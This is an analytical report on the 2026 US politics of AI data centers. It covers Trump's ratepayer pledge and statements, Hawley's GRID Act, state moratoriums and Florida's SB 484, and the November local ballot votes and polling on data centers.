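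Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new generation to meet their data centers' demand and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. MeriTalk reports that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for power and equipment even if they don't use the power.

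The promise about unused power would solve a real problem if the companies kept it. In the earlier example of a data center that never opens, the company would pay the $300 million, and other customers' average rate would stay at 10 cents per kWh instead of rising to 13.

Trump conceded part of the sponsors' complaint by asking for the pledge, although he presented the pledge as a matter of image. He said technology companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will make electricity more expensive. Wright has denied that data centers are raising Americans' bills at all, which, if true, would leave the companies with little to promise.

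No law requires companies to keep the commitments they made in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates." The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), issued by Trump, declares the commitments to be national policy and records that seven companies have accepted them. A proclamation of that kind gives a household no way to recover money if its bill goes up anyway.

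Criticism of the pledge began at once. The headline of the Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) adds that he "offers few details." The Washington Examiner opposes the moratorium, but its *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge to have data centers pay* (2026) noted that Trump had not yet kept his campaign promise to lower electricity costs. Sanders said voters needed more than voluntary assurances, Daly reported. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, doubts the companies can keep the pledge in PJM without the separate auction he wants, because everyone there buys capacity in the same market.

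States could make much of the pledge binding. If a company agrees to a special rate and state regulators approve it, the utility can enforce the terms. *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported that 23 governors had signed the pledge by 23 July, when Trump was due to announce their support. Their signatures may matter because in many states the governor appoints the regulators, but the regulators would still have to approve each rate.

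Congress has done less. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act during his election campaign, and Senate Democrats blocked it. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Desperate Data Center Pivot*, the bill would only have directed state regulators to consider making technology companies cover these costs.

The framework goes further, calling on Congress to ensure that "residential ratepayers do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new AI data centers. The moratorium bill has nearly the same rule for data centers built after the ban, except that it protects all consumers. Trump and Sanders want similar laws on electricity costs but disagree about whether construction should stop until Congress passes them. The framework also calls for faster permits for power plants on data center sites. The bill would probably rule out those plants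 if they burned gas.

### Surrender flags and the AI race

Neither Trump nor the White House seems to have responded directly to the moratorium bill. Daly's report from the day of the announcement discusses the framework and the pledge alongside the bill but quotes no White House response. The bill had little chance of passing a Republican Congress, so Trump had no pressing need to attack it.

The most quoted official remark is Burgum's warning that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China. In *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group that opposes his plans for public land, presents the remark as his response to the bill. But he seems to have been talking about the idea of a moratorium before the bill was introduced, and Senator Fetterman was already agreeing with him on the day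 the sponsors introduced it.

Burgum had been making a broader version of this argument since the start of Trump's term. At an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart in March 2025, he said that a data center takes in electricity and "we manufacture intelligence." Two months later he warned that whoever controlled this manufacture would "control the world." His argument implies that a country that stops building data centers has given up competing, but output also depends on how well data centers are run, and better algorithms have been getting far more out of each chip every year.

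David Sacks, who was still Trump's AI czar, spoke about Sanders's proposal in January, two months before there was a bill. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the United States. In *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, Bove (2026) counts Sanders's call for a moratorium as part of what Sacks meant. Sacks's much-quoted worry that "we could lose the AI race" was about the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws, so attaching it to the moratorium merges two separate points.

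Sacks was more direct in July, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. He wrote on X that this was "concerning" and that America was "tying itself in knots." His examples included bans on new data centers, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His position was less formal by then. Ma (2026) had called him the administration's former AI czar in June, though Axios still described him as a White House adviser.

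Kimi K3 is good evidence that China can compete in models, which is the part of the China argument that should worry the bill's sponsors most. It shows little about the effect of data center bans, though, because New York ordered the first state pause only three days before Sacks wrote, too late to have held back the American models that Kimi K3 beat. Kimi K3's Chinese developer also had far less computing power than its American rivals, which suggests that building more data centers may not be enough to keep the United States ahead.

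### Trump's answer to New York

Trump attacked New York's data center pause the day after Governor Kathy Hochul ordered it, though he did not attack the federal bill. In a post on 15 July, he called the pause a "terrible decision" and described data centers as "Money Machines" and "LIQUID GOLD" for the states that build them. According to Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026), he predicted that Arizona, Florida, Texas and Alabama would try to attract the companies and warned that New York risked losing ground to China on AI. *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) reports that he also accused Hochul of acting for political reasons.

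Hochul responded within hours and kept the order. She said New Yorkers deserved more than scraps, according to Stan's (2026) summary in *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*.

Trump's two warnings don't fit together well. If companies move their projects to Arizona, New York loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States loses hardly any computing power to China. If the projects are canceled, other states gain nothing from New York's mistake. The first warning would not apply to the moratorium bill, which would close every state to new data centers at once.

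Trump also had no obvious way to overrule Hochul, because her order pauses state environmental permits and his own framework lets states decide where AI infrastructure is built. In the post, he only asked New York to change course.

### From "backwards and poor" to "dividends"

Over the summer Trump began criticizing residents who were fighting data centers. In August he wrote that communities should oppose data centers only if they wanted to stay "backwards and poor," and argued that China would gain from the movement against them. At the end of the month, ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) reported that he still supported data centers and was saying they would make communities "successful and rich."

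This was awkward for Republicans facing an election. Vice President JD Vance suggested that technology companies put power back into the grid. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September that they should supply their own power and not build where "there isn't support for them at the local level." Thune's second condition resembles the community veto in the moratorium bill, though he did not propose writing it into federal law.

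On 21 October, less than two weeks before the midterms, Trump moved partway toward them. *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (Quasim, 2026) quotes a post in which he said large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity." He said they would give or sell any surplus to the community or the grid. He also advised companies that wanted to be popular to pay local people a "dividend."

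The word "mandated" is stronger than anything in the pledge, but Trump cited no law or executive order. Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, put the word in quotation marks and added "whatever that means." The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026), reported only that he had "called for" companies to do this.

A president probably lacks the legal authority to require every private data center to generate its own power. States decide most questions about power plants and retail electricity, and Congress has not imposed such a requirement. Trump could, however, amend Executive Order 14318 to require a company to bring its own power plant before it leases federal land or takes a federal loan. That condition would bind only the companies that accept the land or loans.

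A real mandate would help ratepayers in some places, though probably less than Trump suggests. A data center must be connected to the grid before it can sell its surplus, so his idea is closer to putting power plants beside data centers than to Travis Fisher's separate private grids. In Zhou and colleagues' Texas model, gas plants beside data centers reduced the expected rise in household rates but did not prevent it, whereas Trump's post said rates could fall substantially.

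The dividend is a small version of another of the bill's conditions, that technology companies share their wealth with the public. Amazon and Meta had recently promised to invest at least $1 billion each in communities that host their data centers, according to Quasim. Such payments go to people who live near a data center and bear its noise, but they don't help someone in another state who loses a job to AI.

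Trump may be more open to government stakes in AI companies than his allies would like. In June Sacks criticized a separate Sanders bill that would give the government a 50 percent stake in AI companies. He acknowledged that the proposal appealed even to conservatives. Ma reported that Trump hinted he liked the idea of federal stakes.

### After the midterms

Trump does not appear to have changed federal data center policy since Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Associated Press' *Data Centres Took Beating in Midterm Elections* (2026) predicted tougher regulation of the industry even if he stalled action in Washington, which suggests the regulation would come from the states.

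Jassem (2026) calculated in *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* that Democrats took over governorships in states that hold 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity. Governors can influence electricity rates and environmental permits, which Order 14318 leaves largely alone. Their party alone doesn't determine how they will use that power, since Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a moratorium and New York's ordered one.

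*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who had pushed hardest for faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it sounds, because if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, many would have lost in such a good year for Democrats regardless of their views on data centers. Comparing Republicans in similar districts would be more informative. The 41 local ballot measures on data centers are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself, and they sided against data centers almost everywhere.

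Federal land is one place where Congress could reverse Trump's policy without restricting private construction. In November a dozen Democrats in Congress called for limits or a ban on data centers on public lands, according to the National Memo's *Democrats in Congress Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026). ProPublica had earlier reported on the tens of millions of dollars in investments held by Burgum, whose department manages much of that land, and the Democrats were responding to that report. Like the moratorium bill, a ban would have to get past Trump's veto.

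Order 14318 offers loans and grants only "subject to the availability of appropriations," and from January a Democratic Congress will write the spending bills. Congress could decline to fund new data center subsidies by leaving them out of those bills, and many of the free-market writers who oppose the moratorium would welcome that.

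## Conservatives who want limits on data centers

Many Republicans did not share Trump's enthusiasm for data centers. In 2026 a Republican governor signed a law that lets local governments refuse them, and a Republican senator called for a national moratorium. But no Republican in Congress sponsored the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill. The limits Republicans proposed mostly concerned electricity bills and local control rather than the dangers of AI.

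### Hawley: from private power to a moratorium

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, focused first on electricity costs. On 11 February 2026, six weeks before the moratorium bill, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act (S. 3852), according to a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026). KBIA (2026) reported that Hawley said technology companies were "making trillions of dollars" and could afford to pay for their own power.

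Starting 180 days after enactment, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would bar companies from building or running a data center of 20 megawatts or more unless all its power, including backup power, came from outside the public grid. Data centers already running on grid power would have ten years to disconnect. Until then, their owners would need the Secretary of Energy to certify each year that the site did not raise other customers' rates. An owner whose site did raise them could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

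Hawley's GRID Act has no moratorium, but it might stop a lot of construction for a while. A large power plant takes years to build, so a company with a half-finished data center and a promised grid connection would have to find another source of power or wait. The bill is harsher than Sanders's on existing data centers, which his would let keep running as they are. It is more lenient toward the government, because it exempts data centers run by federal agencies or their contractors.

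Hawley's bill would require data centers to use the private power that Travis Fisher wants to legalize. It would also force existing data centers off the grid, which could raise rates for the remaining customers if they still owed money for power lines built to serve those sites.

Hawley went further after the midterms. *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reported on 11 November that he had listed a moratorium among the things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing no rate increases. Nobody could guarantee that rates would never increase, because they also rise with gas prices and storm damage. If he meant increases that data centers cause, his one condition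 resembles one of the moratorium bill's five rules for future sites. In September, Hawley had also introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, which is similar to the bill's rule against subsidies but covers only tax breaks for building in low-income areas.

Hawley shares more of Sanders's worries about AI than this suggests. In 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for children and barring companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program. With Mark Warner, he proposed making employers report layoffs caused by AI. But he put these ideas in separate bills, so a Republican could vote to protect ratepayers without also voting for federal review of AI.

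### Mace, DeSantis and Blackburn

Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican then running for governor of South Carolina, called on 18 May for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in the state. "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid," she said in a release from her office, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026). She repeated the call in July, saying the state needed the year to study the effects on its grid, water and household bills. Members of the South Carolina General Assembly had introduced their own moratorium resolution, *H. 5286* (2026), in February, but it stayed in committee.

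Folks's *Nancy Mace* reports that Mace had earlier urged South Carolina to copy Florida's SB 484. Governor Ron DeSantis signed the bill on 7 May after it passed the Senate 31–6 and the House 92–16, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). By 1 October, utilities had to file new rates designed to keep the costs of large data centers off other customers' bills. Local governments keep the power to reject a project. Water districts must refuse a permit if a data center's use would harm local water resources, according to the Miami Herald.

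The Florida law therefore covers much of what the moratorium bill would require of future data centers, without stopping construction in the meantime. It does not require union jobs or end subsidies. Orlando Weekly reported that DeSantis had wanted a broader law and that the other half of his AI program, protections for consumers against harm from AI products, failed in the legislature.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee took the mildest position. In June she objected to a data center that DC Blox planned near the Nashville Zoo but also called data centers "good and important" for the state, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn takes issue with data center planned near Nashville Zoo* (2026). She was the leading candidate for governor, and local officials of both parties already opposed the project. Her position is compatible with Trump's because he accepts that states and counties decide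 where data centers go.

| | Would it halt construction? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Yes, nationwide and with no end date | Federal approval of AI products, shared profits and five rules for new sites |
| Hawley's GRID Act | Not directly | Data centers get all their power off the grid |
| Hawley's November call | Yes, nationwide | A law guaranteeing no rate increases |
| Mace's proposal | Yes, in South Carolina for one year | Time to study the grid, water and bills |
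| DeSantis's SB 484 | No, but local governments may refuse a site | Data centers cover their own utility costs |
| Blackburn's objection | No | A different outcome at one site |

Other Republicans took up the idea during their campaigns. Vivek Ramaswamy, the party's nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium until the state passed new rules, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Texas governor Greg Abbott paused approvals in September. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it after the election. Abbott lost and had lifted the pause by 27 November, according to Hawking's *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026). Ramaswamy also lost, in a good year for Democrats.

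### Land, bills and distrust of Big Tech

These conservatives emphasize rural land more than the moratorium bill does. Developers like the countryside because it has room for large buildings, but residents there often depend on wells and farmland. James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, complained that companies were building in farming communities and not "next door to Mar-a-Lago," Trump's Florida home. The Missouri Farm Bureau argued that rural people should govern how data centers expand onto farmland.

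Both sides can appeal to property rights. A farmer's claim to sell his land to a data center developer is as strong as his neighbor's claim to a quiet house. Reason's Christian Britschgi sides with the seller, while the rural conservatives who pack zoning hearings side with the neighbor. They can point out that a new data center that drains a shared aquifer harms the properties around it.

Secrecy also angers them. Amy Kremer of Humans First, the group whose origins The Dossier attacked, complains that developers use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to make deals before residents hear about them. Hawley's GRID Act would require companies to disclose land purchases and agreements with utilities or governments. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes him accusing a handful of companies of gathering "a concentration of capital, information, and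 political power without precedent." Sanders could have said the same, but he would tax the wealth or share it out, while Hawley has proposed nothing as sweeping.

At the signing in Florida, DeSantis similarly said it was wrong for some of the wealthiest companies in history to raise people's electricity bills. He was also concerned about jobs and children. In January he said he did not want Floridians to become "road kill with this AI revolution," and he backed limits on the use of AI in mental health care, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*.

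Some conservative outlets took residents' complaints seriously while opposing the bill. Blaze News had listed several of these complaints in its report on the announcement. The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* (2026) calls the frustration "understandable" and says companies have often built data centers before residents understood the drawbacks. It mentions higher power bills, noise of up to 90 decibels, lost jobs and the possibility that AI will worsen division and mental health. Ninety decibels is about as loud as a gas lawn mower, but the article doesn't give the distance from the building, and the sound would be much fainter a few hundred yards away. The article still concludes that America must not let China dominate AI, and it expresses more worry about alarmism than about the technology so far. It offers no rule for deciding when a town's objections should prevail.

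### The New Republic's warning

*What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, an essay published in the left-wing magazine The New Republic about a week after the bill's announcement, supports a moratorium but warns that the way the sponsors presented it might drive conservatives away. The writer, who lives in a rural North Carolina county, says the bill emphasizes redistribution, job displacement and climate justice, whereas local opponents talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. The writer argues that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that outsiders should not impose lasting damage on a community without its consent, but that rural Republicans might abandon the moratorium if it came to look like a progressive cause.

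The essay also gives conservatives a reason to worry about jobs. It compares the push for data centers to the trade agreements of the 1990s, which politicians also defended as necessary for national competitiveness. The furniture and textile factories that had employed the writer's family closed and never came back.

The absence of Republican sponsors fits this argument, as does Hawley's call for his own moratorium with a single condition about rates. But few Republicans would cosponsor any bill from Sanders, so better wording might have gained him only one or two. The local alliances don't seem to have suffered, since conservative towns were voting against data centers by large margins seven months after the announcement. The essay may be right that the wording hurt the bill, but its warning that the wording would break up the wider movement has been wrong so far.

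A national moratorium also conflicts with the essay's principle of local consent, because it would overrule towns that want a data center. Kremer is more consistent on this point. She told Fox News Digital that Humans First does not want a blanket national or statewide ban and would return the decision to communities.

### How many Republicans oppose data centers?

Polls leave little doubt that many conservatives want limits on data centers. In the NBC News exit poll of people who voted on 3 November, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). That figure covers voters of every party, but it implies a minimum for Republicans. If 45 percent of those polled had voted Republican, and every other voter opposed a local data center, those other voters would account for only 55 of the 76 points. The other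 21 points would have to come from Republicans, which means about 47 percent of them would be opposed. Some Democrats surely welcome data centers, so the real Republican figure was probably well over half.

Asking people about their own community reveals little about their views on a moratorium, however. A closer measure is a Bowling Green State University poll in October, in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Trump won 55 percent of Ohio's vote in 2024. If the people polled had voted the same way, at least 47 percent of his supporters must have favored the ban. But a temporary ban could mean six months, and the moratorium bill has no end date. The poll also doesn't show whether those people would accept the bill's other terms, such as federal approval of AI products.

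In the exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure doesn't show which side they took.

### The votes of 3 November

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states. Opponents of data centers won 40 of them, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers.

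Ohio held 21 of the votes. Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky approved outright bans, and all three are in counties where Trump won more than 70 percent of the vote in 2024. Voters in Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Defiance, in another heavily Republican county, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. In Florida, Edgewater wrote a ban into its city charter.

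The margins were wide in Illinois as well. Four townships in Madison County, which Trump carried, asked voters whether they supported future data centers. In Chouteau Township 83 percent said no, and at least 74 percent did in the other three (Miller 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). In Joliet nearly 80 percent voted against, but the vote was advisory, so the city council may ignore it.

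These places are not a fair sample of the country. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens started more than half of the measures, and people are most likely to organize a petition where they already dislike a project. Towns that wanted a data center had little reason to hold a vote. Still, 77 percent of voters across the measures opposed data centers, almost the same as the 76 percent in the national exit poll, so the bias may be smaller than expected.

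None of the measures concerned a national ban. A Piqua resident who voted to keep data centers out of town might support Sanders's bill or be content for Meta to build in the next county. Frazier and the Cato Institute could cite the results as proof that communities can protect themselves without Congress. Sanders could answer that opponents had to fight 41 separate campaigns, and that other towns may not have the right to hold a vote.

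Humans First compared election results in 1,540 counties across 16 states, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026). Deep-red counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than similar counties without them. The shift was only 0.75 points after controlling for factors such as population and recent voting trends. Republican vote totals fell further in the counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals showed no clear change. This looks more like Republicans staying home than switching parties, though the group says county figures can't establish which happened.

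The nine deep-red host counties that its bus tour visited moved 2.2 points, even after controls. The tour might have persuaded people, or the organizers may have picked places where residents were already angry. The group campaigns against data centers and has an interest in frightening Republican politicians, but it concedes that its analysis shows an association and not a cause. A shift of 0.75 points would matter only in a close statewide race, since a deep-red county would stay Republican anyway.
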